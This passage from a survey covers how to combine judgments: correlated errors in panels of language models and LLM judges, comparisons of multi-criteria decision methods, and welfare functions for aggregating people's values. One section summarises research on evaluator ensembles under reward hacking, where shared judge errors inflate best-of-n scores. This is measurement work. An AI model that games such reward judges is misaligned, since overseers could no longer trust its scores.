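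*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that if all the models are wrong together on a fraction β of questions, no rule that chooses one of their answers can be right on more than 1 − β. Chen also proves that the correlations between pairs of models do not determine β. They do not determine the accuracy of a majority vote either. For example, suppose three models each get half of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong, and no two models' errors are correlated. A majority vote could be right on 75% of the questions or on only 25%, depending on how the errors of all three models overlap.

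- In one case, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions, and exactly one is wrong on each of the rest. A majority vote is wrong 25% of the time.
- In another, none is wrong on a quarter of the questions, and exactly two are wrong on each of the rest. A majority vote is wrong 75% of the time.

The formula gives three effective votes in both cases. It is exact for the variance of an average, but only a rough guide to how often a majority will be right.

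Reaching Chen's limit requires knowing which model to trust on each question. Chen tried four methods of predicting this on a mix of benchmarks. The best model was right on 92.3% of the questions, and at least one of 15 models was right on 96.7%. One method captured about 9% of the possible gain, with an interval that included zero, and the other three matched or did worse than always using the best model.

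*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) derives the lowest error rate that any aggregation rule can achieve with an unlimited, idealised panel of equally accurate models. Each model's chance of error depends partly on a factor that affects them all, such as the difficulty of the question. The limit is Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ), where ε is each model's error rate, ρ is the correlation between the underlying variables that determine whether each model errs, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model is wrong 30% of the time, lowering ρ from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the limit from 23% to 12%. A plain majority vote approaches the same limit as the panel grows, so under these assumptions no other rule can do better with an unlimited panel.

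Real models can fail together even more often than this kind of model predicts. Chen found that all 67 models in a panel failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, compared with a predicted 2.1%.

### Changing the panel instead of the rule

The effective size of a panel also depends on what the panel is trying to estimate. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, expanded Kohli's test to 32 models. When they scored each answer as right or wrong, the panel was still worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes. They then measured how closely the panel's votes matched the share of people who chose each label. On this measure, the 32 models did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people.

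The two measures differ because a right-or-wrong score ignores which wrong label a model chose. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% a third, a model that chooses the second label and a model that chooses the third get the same score. But their errors are in different directions, so they partly cancel in an estimate of what people think.

Li and colleagues also searched for better panels of five and seven models by starting with the most accurate models and replacing at most two. This raised a measure of the variety in the panel's errors by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The models they removed ranked in the top six for accuracy and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd, so a weaker judge can improve a panel if it makes different mistakes.

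Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for such judges without using correct answers. They measured how well a compression program could exploit shared patterns in two models' responses to unrelated prompts. Pairs with fewer shared patterns tended to give the same wrong answer less often. Five-model panels chosen to have fewer shared patterns gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than random panels of similar ability, and slightly more correct ones. This modest gain came from changing the inputs while keeping the rule the same.

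### Shared insight and shared error can look identical

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why a panel's scores cannot show how reliable the panel is. They write judge j's score for a response as:

rⱼ = q + bⱼ + eⱼ

Here q is the true quality of the response, bⱼ is the judge's generosity on that prompt, and eⱼ is an error that varies between responses and averages zero. The errors can affect which response wins, but generosity can't, because it raises the score of every response to a prompt equally.

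Each error can have a part c that all the judges share, called a common-mode error, and a part uⱼ of the judge's own. If these parts are independent and all J judges are equally generous, then:

- variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J
- expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement here means the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. The shared error moves every score and the mean by the same amount, so it does not affect disagreement. Averaging reduces the separate errors but not the shared one.

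Suppose a panel of four judges has no shared error, and each judge has a separate error with a variance of 1. The error variance of their average is 0.25, and their expected disagreement is 0.75. On a second panel, four judges have a shared error with a variance of 1, and each has a separate error with a variance of 0.1. Their expected disagreement is a tenth as large, at 0.075, but the error variance of their average is about four times as large, at 1.025. Someone who chose between the panels by how closely their members agreed would therefore choose the less accurate one.

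Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect the shared error from the scores alone without further assumptions. If a quantity h varies between responses and averages zero, we can add it to every response's true quality and subtract it from every judge's error without changing any of the scores. The table shows two worlds that differ in exactly this way.

| Response | Scores from three judges | Mean score | True quality if the judges share an insight | True quality if they share an error |
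|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 9, 7 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 6, 5, 7 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 4, 5, 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Judges scoring four responses might recognise sound reasoning, or they might reward length when the longer responses happen to be worse. In both cases, the mean, median, product and minimum could all rank the responses A, B, C, D, with the judges disagreeing by the same amount on every response. A would be the best response in the first case and the worst in the second. Perfect agreement between the rules is therefore no evidence about which case we are in, and neither are more scores from judges of the same kind.

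The shared error matters more when a system searches for high scores. Afrin and Shihab study best-of-n selection, which draws n candidate responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If the error in the judges' average score is normally distributed with variance v, the expected overstatement in the winner's score is at most √(2v ln n), not counting any tendency to score all responses too high. With 32 candidates and judges whose errors have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.65, this bound is 2.63 for one judge, 2.26 for four and 2.12 for an unlimited number, so most of the possible overstatement remains however many judges are added.

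Their test on real reward models used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The plain mean chose a correct answer 10.0% of the time. The five alternatives, which included the minimum and weights based on correlations, ranged from 7.5% to 10.8%, and none differed clearly from the mean. However, the test could easily have missed a modest difference, because the model that wrote the answers was so weak that only about 37% of the problems had a correct answer to choose. The rules did differ in how much they overstated the chosen answer's quality, with the best single judge overstating it clearly more than the mean did.

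### Two outside measures of quality

Detecting a panel's shared error requires comparing its scores with something outside the panel. A single outside measure isn't enough if it has its own errors. Suppose it equals q + η, where η is noise. Subtracting it from the judges' scores subtracts the same η from every judge's error, so the noise looks exactly like an error that the judges share.

Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to use two outside measures, with errors η₁ and η₂. They calculate the panel's average error against each measure, multiply the two results, and average over many responses. With ē as the true average error, the product is:

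(ē − η₁)(ē − η₂) = ē² − ēη₁ − ēη₂ + η₁η₂

If the outside measures' errors are unrelated to the judges' errors and to each other, the last three terms average to zero, leaving the variance of ē, including the shared part. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, one measure with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two such measures gave 0.623.

The estimate is reliable only if the errors are unrelated. If both outside measures also reward length, the judges' preference for length disappears from the estimate. If the measures share a different fault, the estimate is too high. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an exact check of a mathematical answer and a separate judge.

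Such pairs are hard to find for open-ended questions. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible outside measures. The models' rankings correlated at 0.42 on mathematics but at −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which suggests that at least one measured quality poorly there. Even on mathematics, where an exact check was available, 80 prompts were far too few for a useful guarantee about the panel's error. Afrin and Shihab estimate that such a guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs of responses, which is why the remedy has so far worked only in simulation.

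The alternative is to assume something about the structure of the errors. *CARE* (2026) treats the scores as a mixture of true quality and other influences that several judges share, and separates them without using correct answers. It proves that this works under its assumptions. One version of those assumptions is that a dominant pattern in the scores represents quality, which would hold in only one of the two worlds in the example above. CARE, one of the five alternatives in Afrin and Shihab's mathematics test, did no better there than the mean.

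### Evidence that a better rule can help

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that better aggregation rules consistently beat a majority vote. When models err independently, the most accurate rule gives a model with accuracy x a weight of ln[(K − 1)x/(1 − x)], where K is the number of possible answers. For yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. In a panel of one stronger model and two weaker ones, the stronger model therefore outvotes the other two, which raises the panel's accuracy from 86.8% under a majority vote to 90%.

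Ai and colleagues estimate these accuracies from how often the models agree, without using correct answers. Here, the strong model agrees with each weak one 66% of the time, and the weak ones agree with each other 58% of the time. If the errors are independent, only one set of better-than-chance accuracies produces those figures. Ai and colleagues used this method to combine four strong models on three datasets.

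| Accuracy (%) | Majority vote | Estimated weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (choosing the better response) | 72.21 | 73.66 | 73.14 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.32 | 90.37 | 91.02 |
| ARMMAN (predicting who leaves a health programme) | 85.24 | 85.78 | 85.32 |

The gains are between half a point and one and a half points, and the weighted panel beat the best single model on two of the three datasets. Across 16 combinations of strong and weak models, the improvement was sometimes as large as 14 points. Kohli's judges had error rates between 28% and 36% on MNLI, so their accuracies were too similar for weighting by accuracy to help much. The choice of rule matters more when some members of a panel are much better than others.

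The weights also raised accuracy from 17.2% to 24.8% on MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong answer. At most two models can be right on these questions, so a majority vote can at best tie. Better weights can break such ties in favour of the stronger models, but the panel still got about three quarters of these questions wrong.

Shared errors can also mislead this method. If the two weak models in the example always gave the same answer, an analyst who assumed independent errors would conclude that both were perfect and that the strong model was right only 66% of the time. The panel would then follow the weak pair and be right 70% of the time. This problem may explain why Dawid-Skene, which also learns from agreement, did worse than a plain majority on MNLI in Kohli's results. Ai and colleagues still found gains of 0.5 to 2.2 points when they combined all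 eight of their models, including pairs from the same family.

*When AI Advisors Agree* shows that aggregation rules can conflict even when the inputs have a common source. All the advisers in its council were versions of Google's Gemini, and their forecasts of asset returns had pairwise correlations of 0.38 to 0.70. Yet their agreement looked like a sign of accuracy under one rule but not the other. The mean forecast was typically only about three percentage points from zero, so its sign could easily change.

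The same study found that advisers agreed most about stable assets, where any modest forecast would have been close. Their average error was 10.3 percentage points in the quarter of cases where their forecasts were closest together and 21.1 points in the quarter where they were furthest apart. Predicting no change in price would have given errors of 9.9 and 21.2 points, so closer agreement was no clear sign of more skilful forecasting. The agreement reflected something all the advisers could see about the asset.

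## Winner or whole ranking: evidence from multi-criteria decision methods

Multi-criteria decision analysis is a family of methods for ranking options on several criteria. For example, an analyst might rank sites for a reservoir on cost, capacity and damage to wildlife. The analyst starts with a table with a row for each option and a column for each criterion, and gives each criterion a weight. The criteria take the place of voters or judges, and the method is the aggregation rule.

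*Widely Used Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Methods* (Danielson, 2026) ranks popular methods by visibility and use rather than by performance, so an analyst can't use the ranking to judge whether another method would have changed the result. *VISTA* (Susmaga, Szczȩch and Brzezinski, 2025) offers a way to visualise ranking methods, because decision makers often struggle to understand why the results differ.

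Researchers can fill the tables of options and criteria with random numbers so that the criteria are unrelated, and any agreement between methods then cannot come from correlated criteria. Most comparisons of methods report how similar the whole rankings are, although many decisions require only a winner.

### Four methods and four flats

- Simple additive weighting takes the weighted mean of an option's scores.
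- TOPSIS measures each option's distance from an imaginary ideal option, which has the best score on every criterion, and from an imaginary worst option. If these distances are D⁺ and D⁻, the result is D⁻/(D⁺ + D⁻), and the highest wins.
- VIKOR uses an option's weighted shortfalls from the best score on each criterion. It takes their total and the largest single one, rescales both to run from 0 to 1 across the options, and combines them with weights of v and 1 − v. The lowest result wins.
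- PROMETHEE II compares every pair of options on every criterion. An option's result is the average preference for it over the others, minus the average preference for the others over it.

In the simplest version of PROMETHEE II, any advantage on a criterion counts fully, however small. If the criteria have equal weights, this produces the same ranking as a Borda count in which each criterion is a voter.

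The other three methods need normalisation, which puts all the criteria on a common scale. Min–max scaling gives the best option on each criterion a 1, the worst a 0, and the rest values in proportion to where they fall between the two.

Suppose someone compares four flats on rent, size and location, with equal weights and min–max scores. The table shows two ways of assigning the same four location scores to the flats. In one, the flats that do well on rent and size also have good locations, and in the other they mostly don't.

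| Flat | Rent | Size | Location, aligned | Location, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 0 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the conflicting version, flat A is a distance of 1 from the ideal point (1, 1, 1) and √2, or 1.414, from the worst point (0, 0, 0), so its TOPSIS score is 1.414/2.414, or 0.586. Equal weights shrink both distances by the same factor, so they don't affect the score.

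| Flat | Additive, aligned | TOPSIS, aligned | Additive, conflicting | TOPSIS, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.883 | 0.816 | 0.667 | 0.586 |
| B | 0.767 | 0.733 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| C | 0.367 | 0.368 | 0.367 | 0.368 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.414 |

With aligned criteria, additive weighting, TOPSIS, PROMETHEE II and VIKOR (with v = 0.5) all rank the flats A, B, C, D. With conflicting criteria, additive weighting still gives A, B, C, D, but TOPSIS gives B, A, D, C and VIKOR gives B, A, C, D. PROMETHEE II ties A with B and C with D.

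The swaps follow a pattern. Let s be the sum of an option's scores on n criteria and q the sum of their squares. Then D⁻² is proportional to q and D⁺² to n − 2s + q, so:

(D⁺/D⁻)² = 1 − (2s − n)/q

A lower ratio means a better TOPSIS result. If two options have the same total, the one with more uneven scores has the larger q, which worsens its result when the average score is above one half and improves it when the average is below. B therefore overtakes A, because A's scores are uneven and mostly good, and D overtakes C, because D's scores are uneven and mostly bad. Additive weighting uses only the total, so unevenness does not affect its ranking.

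### Agreement on random numbers

Ceballos, Lamata and Pelta (2016), in *A comparative analysis of multi-criteria decision-making methods*, generated 1,600 random tables with 3 to 9 options, 5 to 20 criteria and equal weights. They ranked the options in each table with TOPSIS, with VIKOR at three values of its parameter v, and with multi-MOORA, which merges three rankings, based on a weighted sum, a worst shortfall and a product. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

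At v = 1, VIKOR uses only the total shortfall, so it gives the same order as additive weighting with min–max scores. Its average correlation with TOPSIS was 0.88 across the 600 tables of sizes for which all the methods usually produced a ranking. The correlation fell to 0.75 at v = 0.5 and to 0.33 at v = 0, where only the worst shortfall counts. The correlation between VIKOR at v = 0 and VIKOR at v = 1 was only 0.35, so changing v from 1 to 0 altered the ranking far more than replacing VIKOR at v = 1 with TOPSIS.

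Some of that gap comes from ties. With equal weights and min–max scores, every option that is worst on some criterion has the same largest shortfall, so at v = 0 these options all tie for last. If every option is worst on something, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no ranking unless v is 1. This happened in all 100 tables with three options and 20 criteria.

The 0.88 is good evidence that some methods are inherently similar, because random criteria share neither content nor errors. Additive weighting and TOPSIS both reward high scores on every criterion and let strength on one make up for weakness on another. The agreement largely disappears with a worst-shortfall rule, which does not let strengths offset weaknesses.

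### A high correlation with a different winner

When many options are ranked, two methods can choose different winners and still produce almost perfectly correlated rankings. For m options, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/[m(m² − 1)], where d is the difference between an option's two ranks. If the rankings differ only in the order of the top two options, Σd² is 2, and the correlation is 0.5 with three options, 0.9 with five, 0.988 with ten and 0.99999 with a hundred.

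A high correlation also leaves room for many smaller changes. With 100 options, a correlation of 0.99 means that the average squared change in rank is about 17, so an option typically moves about four places, which could easily change a shortlist of five. Two rankings can also have the same winner but a low correlation. For example, the orders A, B, C, D and A, D, C, B have a correlation of only 0.2.

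In *A comparison between TOPSIS and SAW methods*, Ciardiello and Genovese (2023) used nine measures of similarity to compare TOPSIS with additive weighting on 600 random tables, each with 25 to 100 options and three, six or nine criteria. With the usual straight-line distance in TOPSIS, Spearman's correlation rose with the number of options, but the share of options with exactly the same rank fell. A longer list has more options with nearly equal scores, so a slight difference between formulas moves more of them, but each move is small relative to the list. They found that agreement generally rose with the number of options, though less clearly for the first-ranked options alone.

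### Scaling can matter more than the formula

Ciardiello and Genovese also tried a version of TOPSIS that measures distance by adding up the gaps on each criterion, and its rankings were extremely close to those of additive weighting. The two methods give identical rankings if they use the same scaled scores. On each criterion, an option's gap from the worst score and its gap from the best score add up to the full range. The total distance from the worst (D⁻) and the total distance from the best (D⁺) therefore have the same sum for every option, so ranking by D⁻/(D⁺ + D⁻) is the same as ranking by the weighted sum. The remaining differences in their experiment must come from scaling, because they scaled the scores for TOPSIS but not for additive weighting.

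Ceballos and colleagues' results show a similar effect. Their versions of TOPSIS and multi-MOORA both use vector scaling, which divides each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its column, while VIKOR uses min–max scaling. The table gives the range of average correlations across the four criteria counts tested.

| Options | TOPSIS and multi-MOORA (same scaling) | TOPSIS and VIKOR with v = 1 (different scaling) |
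|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.81–0.88 | 0.51–0.68 |
| 5 | 0.84–0.87 | 0.78–0.80 |
| 7 | 0.85–0.87 | 0.85–0.88 |
| 9 | 0.84–0.88 | 0.88–0.91 |

The methods that share a scaling agree about equally well however many options there are, although multi-MOORA has the more complicated formula. The methods with different scalings agree much less when there are only three options. Min–max scaling stretches three random numbers to the full range whether they start close together or far apart, which in effect gives some criteria extra weight. With more options, the numbers nearly fill the range on every criterion, so the two scalings have almost the same effect.

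Sałabun, Wątróbski and Shekhovtsov (2020), in *Are MCDA Methods Benchmarkable?*, separated scaling from the formula more directly. They generated 1,000 random tables for each of 20 sizes, with two to five criteria and up to 100 options, and treated about half the criteria as costs. They compared TOPSIS under several scalings and with other methods, including COPRAS, which adds up an option's benefits and adds a term that shrinks as its costs rise. The table gives average correlations for five criteria with equal weights, using a version of Spearman's measure in which the top places count more.

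| Comparison | 3 options | 10 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPSIS, min–max and vector scaling | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.995 |
| TOPSIS, min–max and sum scaling | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| TOPSIS and PROMETHEE II | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| TOPSIS and COPRAS | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Switching to sum scaling changed the TOPSIS ranking more than switching to a different method did, probably because of how sum scaling treats costs. It replaces each cost with its reciprocal and divides by the total of the reciprocals. Costs of 0.01, 0.5 and 1 become 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, so halving a cost from 1 to 0.5 raises its scaled value by only 0.01. Under min–max scaling, the same three costs become 1, 0.51 and 0.

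The 0.99 agreement between TOPSIS and PROMETHEE II is partly due to the use of random numbers as scores. Sałabun and colleagues used the simplest version of PROMETHEE II, which considers only the order of the options on each criterion. When 100 scores are spread evenly, an option's rank on a criterion is almost proportional to its score, so a method based on ranks loses very little information. Real scores often have clusters and outliers, which can make methods based on ranks and methods based on scores give quite different results.

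In the same study, Sałabun and colleagues report that VIKOR, applied to unscaled tables, gave rankings almost unrelated to those of other methods, but this result is an error. In one of their printed examples, an option that is best on all three criteria comes third. VIKOR cannot rank it third if the cost criteria are correctly marked as costs, because the option has no shortfalls. Treating the cost criterion as a benefit reproduces their ranking exactly, so the near-zero correlations are not evidence about the method.

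The choice of scaling can also change the winner in an ordinary decision. Suppose three flats have areas of 52, 50 and 51 square metres and location ratings of 6, 9 and 4, and the two criteria count equally. With min–max scaling, additive weighting gives the first flat 0.70 and the second 0.50, because a difference of two square metres counts as much as the five points between the best and worst locations. If the analyst instead divides each score by the best one on that criterion, the first flat gets 0.83 and the second 0.98.

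Min–max scaling also makes the winner depend on options that nobody wants. If someone adds a flat of 20 square metres with a location rating of 4, the gap between 50 and 52 square metres becomes small on the new scale. The second flat's score rises to 0.97 and it wins, although nothing about the original flats has changed. This violates the kind of independence that Arrow required. Additive weighting avoids such reversals only if the scale does not depend on which options are in the table, though Ciardiello and Genovese describe it as free of them.

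### Six decisions about derelict buildings

*Measuring Congruence of Ranking Results Applying Particular MCDM Methods* (Antucheviciene, Zakarevicius and Zavadskas, 2011) compares methods on a real problem, what to do with derelict farm buildings in Lithuania. The options were to convert them for business, improve them for farming, or demolish them and recycle the materials. The paper ranks these options on 15 criteria for three kinds of area under two regional policies, one maintaining each region's existing economic potential and the other aiming for balanced development. The table shows the winners.

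| Area and policy | COPRAS | TOPSIS, vector scaling | TOPSIS, range scaling | VIKOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing, maintain | Convert | Convert | Convert | Farm |
| Growing, balance | Farm | Convert | Farm | Farm |
| Declining, maintain | Farm | Farm | Farm | Farm |
| Declining, balance | Convert | Convert | Convert | Convert |
| Buffer, maintain | Convert | Convert | Demolish | Demolish |
| Buffer, balance | Convert | Convert | Convert | Convert |

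All four columns have the same winner in three of the six decisions, but the same full order in only one. Changing the scaling in TOPSIS changed the winner twice. Some of the conflicts were near-ties. In the first row, VIKOR ranked farming first by only 0.36 to 0.38, where lower is better. The conflict was larger for the buffer area, where COPRAS gave conversion 0.44 and demolition 0.24, while VIKOR gave demolition its best possible score. The two methods that scale by the range of the scores ranked demolition first there, and the other two ranked conversion first.

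Antucheviciene and colleagues then varied the scores and weights to make 234 further tables. The two versions of TOPSIS correlated at 0.83, although they had given different winners in a third of the real decisions. TOPSIS correlated with VIKOR at 0.74 with range scaling and 0.56 with vector scaling. The lowest correlation was 0.36, between COPRAS and VIKOR. No two different methods agreed as well as the two versions of TOPSIS, so the formula mattered more than the scaling in these tables.

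### Predicting people's own rankings

Leoneti (2016), in *Considerations Regarding the Choice of Ranking Multiple Criteria Decision Making Methods*, asked 20 Brazilian students to rank five holidays described by eight criteria, including cost, safety and scenery. The students also ranked the criteria, and Leoneti turned these rankings into weights. He then used five methods to rank the holidays for each student.

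TOPSIS and ELECTRE III, which is based on pairwise comparisons, each reproduced the full rankings of four of the 20 students. Additive weighting and PROMETHEE II each reproduced two, and TODIM, which treats losses differently from gains, reproduced none. But TOPSIS and PROMETHEE II each matched the first choices of 15 students, and additive weighting matched those of 14.

The 20% is the rate at which each method's full ranking matched a student's, not the rate at which the methods agreed with each other. A student may have ignored some criteria or weighed them differently from the formula. The rate is still far above chance, since five holidays can be ranked in 120 ways. The first choices are better evidence of agreement between the methods. TOPSIS and PROMETHEE II each matched the first choices of 15 of the 20 students, so they must have chosen the same holiday for at least ten.

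Leoneti printed the full rankings from all five methods for one student. TOPSIS ranked the holidays A, B, D, C, E. Additive weighting, PROMETHEE II and TODIM gave A, C, D, B, E, and ELECTRE III gave D, A, C, B, E. Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, is 0.79 for the five rankings. This is high, partly because every method put E last, but ELECTRE III would still give the student a different holiday from the other four methods.

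Leoneti reports 0.76 for this student because the calculation used the letters of the holidays in each position instead of the holidays' ranks. The same mistake raises the correlation between the student's own ranking and the additive weighting ranking from 0.6 to 0.9. The study's correlations are therefore unreliable, and so is its finding that the methods differed significantly for more than half the students. The counts of matching rankings and first choices don't depend on this calculation.

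In a hundred trials, Leoneti also changed one of this student's weights at random by 20%. The first choice changed five times under TOPSIS and never under the other methods. For this student, switching to ELECTRE III mattered more than a moderate error in the weights.

### Why real tables give mixed results

Ciardiello and Genovese note that applied studies comparing additive weighting with TOPSIS disagree, with some finding extremely different rankings and others very similar ones. Hajkowicz and Higgins compared five methods on six published decisions about water resources, and Antucheviciene and colleagues describe the agreement as strong. Tests on random tables cannot show which result is typical, because the criteria in those tables are neither aligned nor opposed, while real criteria can be either. The example of the four flats shows how much this matters. When criteria are strongly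 aligned, methods agree for the same reason that weights matter little for correlated measures. The formula and the scaling affect the ranking more when criteria conflict, as pollution and health care do in the city rankings.

Screening out weak options can increase the conflict between criteria. An analyst may begin by removing every option that another option beats on all criteria. If there are two criteria, they must then rank the remaining options in exactly opposite orders, because any option that is better on one has to be worse on the other. In elections and forecasting, by contrast, removing weak candidates or forecasts tends to make the results of different rules more similar.

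Real tables also tend to be smaller than the random ones. The Lithuanian decisions had three options and the holiday example had five, while Sałabun and colleagues used up to 100 and Ciardiello and Genovese used at least 25. Correlations from large tables are therefore a poor guide to small decisions, where scaling matters more and each swap changes a larger share of the ranking.

This evidence gives some support to the view that the rule seldom matters for whole rankings, at least among methods that let strengths offset weaknesses and use similar scaling. The high correlations on random tables also show that the agreement does not come only from shared inputs. The evidence on winners better fits the view that the rule makes a difference in the cases that are important. The methods mostly agreed on the students' favourite holidays, but in the buffer area the choice between converting a building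 and demolishing it depended on how the analyst scaled the scores. Six related decisions are too few to show how common such cases are.

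## Whether rules agree when people's values diverge

Ranking methods disagree more when criteria conflict, and people's values can conflict too. But in an early experiment with language models, the choice of social welfare function made no reliable difference to how satisfied people were.

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, asked British people in groups of four or five to write short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements that the group might accept. A reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each candidate, and a utilitarian, Nash or egalitarian welfare function combined these predictions into one score per candidate. The participants then rated the chosen statements from 1 (strongly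 disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

Statements chosen for the highest predicted mean did not have the highest mean ratings, and statements chosen for the highest predicted minimum did not best satisfy the most dissenting person. Both would be expected if the function mattered. In the only comparison that differed clearly from chance, the utilitarian statements had higher minimum ratings than the egalitarian ones, the opposite of what was expected. These results only measure how well the statements satisfied people, so the three functions may still have chosen different statements that people liked about equally.

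Bakker and colleagues think part of the reason is that choosing statements for a high mean rating also raised the lowest ratings. On questions that divided the group, everyone at least mildly agreed with the utilitarian statement 40.8% of the time, compared with 31.9% for statements the same model wrote without any selection. The table shows how four people rated statements from three versions of the system on whether to ban smoking in the home.

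| Statement | Ratings | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban it in public places but not at home | 5, 7, 3, 7 | 5.5 | 735 | 3 |
| Ban it at home if children are present | 4, 6, 2, 4 | 4.0 | 192 | 2 |
| Ban it at home | 2, 3, 6, 3 | 3.5 | 108 | 2 |

The first statement wins under all three functions. This is common when ratings are fairly close together. If a statement's ratings have mean m and variance s², their geometric mean, which gives the same ranking as the product, is roughly m − s²/(2m). The utilitarian and Nash functions therefore rank two statements differently only if one has a higher mean and divides people more. For example, ratings of 7, 7, 7, 2 and 2 have a higher mean than 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4, but a lower product (1,372 against 2,500). A model trained to write consensus statements probably produces few statements with ratings like the first set.

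### Other reasons the welfare functions may have agreed

The experiment's design suggests several other explanations, although these are inferences that Bakker and colleagues did not test.

The candidates may have been too similar for the functions to choose different ones. All 16 came from one model reading the same opinions, and only the random sampling and the order of the opinions varied. If the candidates differed mainly in how well they were written, everyone's ratings would rise and fall together and every function would choose the best-written one. People also rated the utilitarian statements higher for quality, which gives this explanation some support. Choosing the best of 16 candidates beat making no selection in only about six comparisons out of ten. Switching from one function to another would probably have an even smaller effect, which the experiment could easily have missed.

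The reward model's errors may also have hidden a difference. An egalitarian choice depends on the lowest of four or five predictions, and that prediction is often low only because of a large error. A mean is less sensitive to any one error. This could explain why the egalitarian statements did no better on the minimum.

The scores also have no fixed zero point, because the reward model learned only which of two statements a person with a given opinion would prefer. Adding a constant to all of one person's scores would fit the training data equally well, but, as with the three judges' scores, it can change a choice based on the minimum or the product.

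Finally, the groups were small, and on about half the questions everyone in the group was on the same side from the start. A function designed to protect dissenters makes little difference in those cases.

### Values as directions

In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) study what happens when people disagree about how to weigh the features of a decision. They represent each person's values as a list of weights called a scoring vector. For example, someone deciding which patient should receive a kidney might give a positive weight to life expectancy and a negative one to the chance of rejection. The patient with the higher weighted sum comes first. Doubling all the weights doesn't change the ranking, so only the vector's direction matters.

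The angle between two people's vectors measures how much they disagree. If the differences between patients point equally often in every direction, two people whose vectors are φ degrees apart rank a fraction φ/180 of all patient pairs in opposite order. At 90 degrees they disagree on half the pairs, and at 180 degrees on all of them.

Baharav and colleagues compared five rules:

- The arithmetic mean adds up the voters' vectors, each scaled to the same length.
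- The angular mean is the direction with the smallest total squared angle to the voters' vectors.
- The geometric median minimises the total distance to the vectors, which limits the influence of outliers.
- The Borda count combines the voters' rankings of each new batch of options.
- Proportional Sequential Borda (PSB) gives first place to the Borda winner, reduces the weight of the voters who contributed most to that win, and repeats this for each remaining place.

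The studies estimated the vectors from people's choices between pairs of options. They covered kidney allocation, food donations and the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident.

| Data | Voters | Average angle between voters | Largest angle between voters | Largest angle between the three vector rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | 137 | 21° | 54° | 0.9° |
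| Food donations | 19 | 62° | 110° | 4.2° |
| Kidneys, main study | 404 | 57° | 147° | 5.7° |
| Kidneys, small study 1 | 17 | 49° | 85° | 3.4° |
| Kidneys, small study 2 | 43 | 40° | 88° | 6.4° |

In the two small kidney studies, the most opposed voters disagreed about nearly half of all pairs, but the vector rules were only 0.3 to 6.4 degrees apart. Any two of these rules would therefore order at most 3.6% of pairs differently. The main kidney study had a similar result, even though its most opposed voters disagreed about 82% of pairs. In all five datasets, the choice of vector rule made little difference to the ranking.

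The Moral Machine figures probably understate disagreement. Each "voter" is a country, represented by one vector fitted to at least 1,000 pooled responses, so pooling had already averaged out disagreements within countries.

The two means are close because they balance nearly the same quantities. With two features, the voters' angles on one side of the angular mean cancel out those on the other. For the arithmetic mean, the sines of the angles cancel out instead. A small angle in radians is almost equal to its sine. For example, 20 degrees is 0.349 radians, and its sine is 0.342. Baharav and colleagues prove that if all voters are within 20 degrees of some direction, the two means are at most about 3.4 degrees apart.

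Beyond 90 degrees, the farther a voter is from the arithmetic mean, the less they turn it. Since sin 150° equals sin 30°, a voter 150 degrees away turns the mean no more than one 30 degrees away, and a voter in the opposite direction doesn't turn it at all.

### What an average gives a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, had already examined this problem for two groups whose members each share one vector. Let the minority be a fraction α of the population, and let φ be the angle between the groups. The arithmetic mean is then at an angle a from the majority's vector, where:

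tan a = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

The minority wins a fraction a/φ of the disputed pairs. The angular mean is at an angle of αφ from the majority's vector, so under this rule the share of disputed pairs the minority wins always equals its share of the population. The table shows the results for a minority of 30%.

| Angle between groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes the minority wins, arithmetic mean | Disputes the minority wins, angular mean | All pairs on which the two means disagree |
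|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% | 30% | 0.1% |
| 60° | 33% | 28% | 30% | 0.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 30% | 2.1% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% | 30% | 6.0% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% | 30% | 14.5% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% | 30% | 24.3% |

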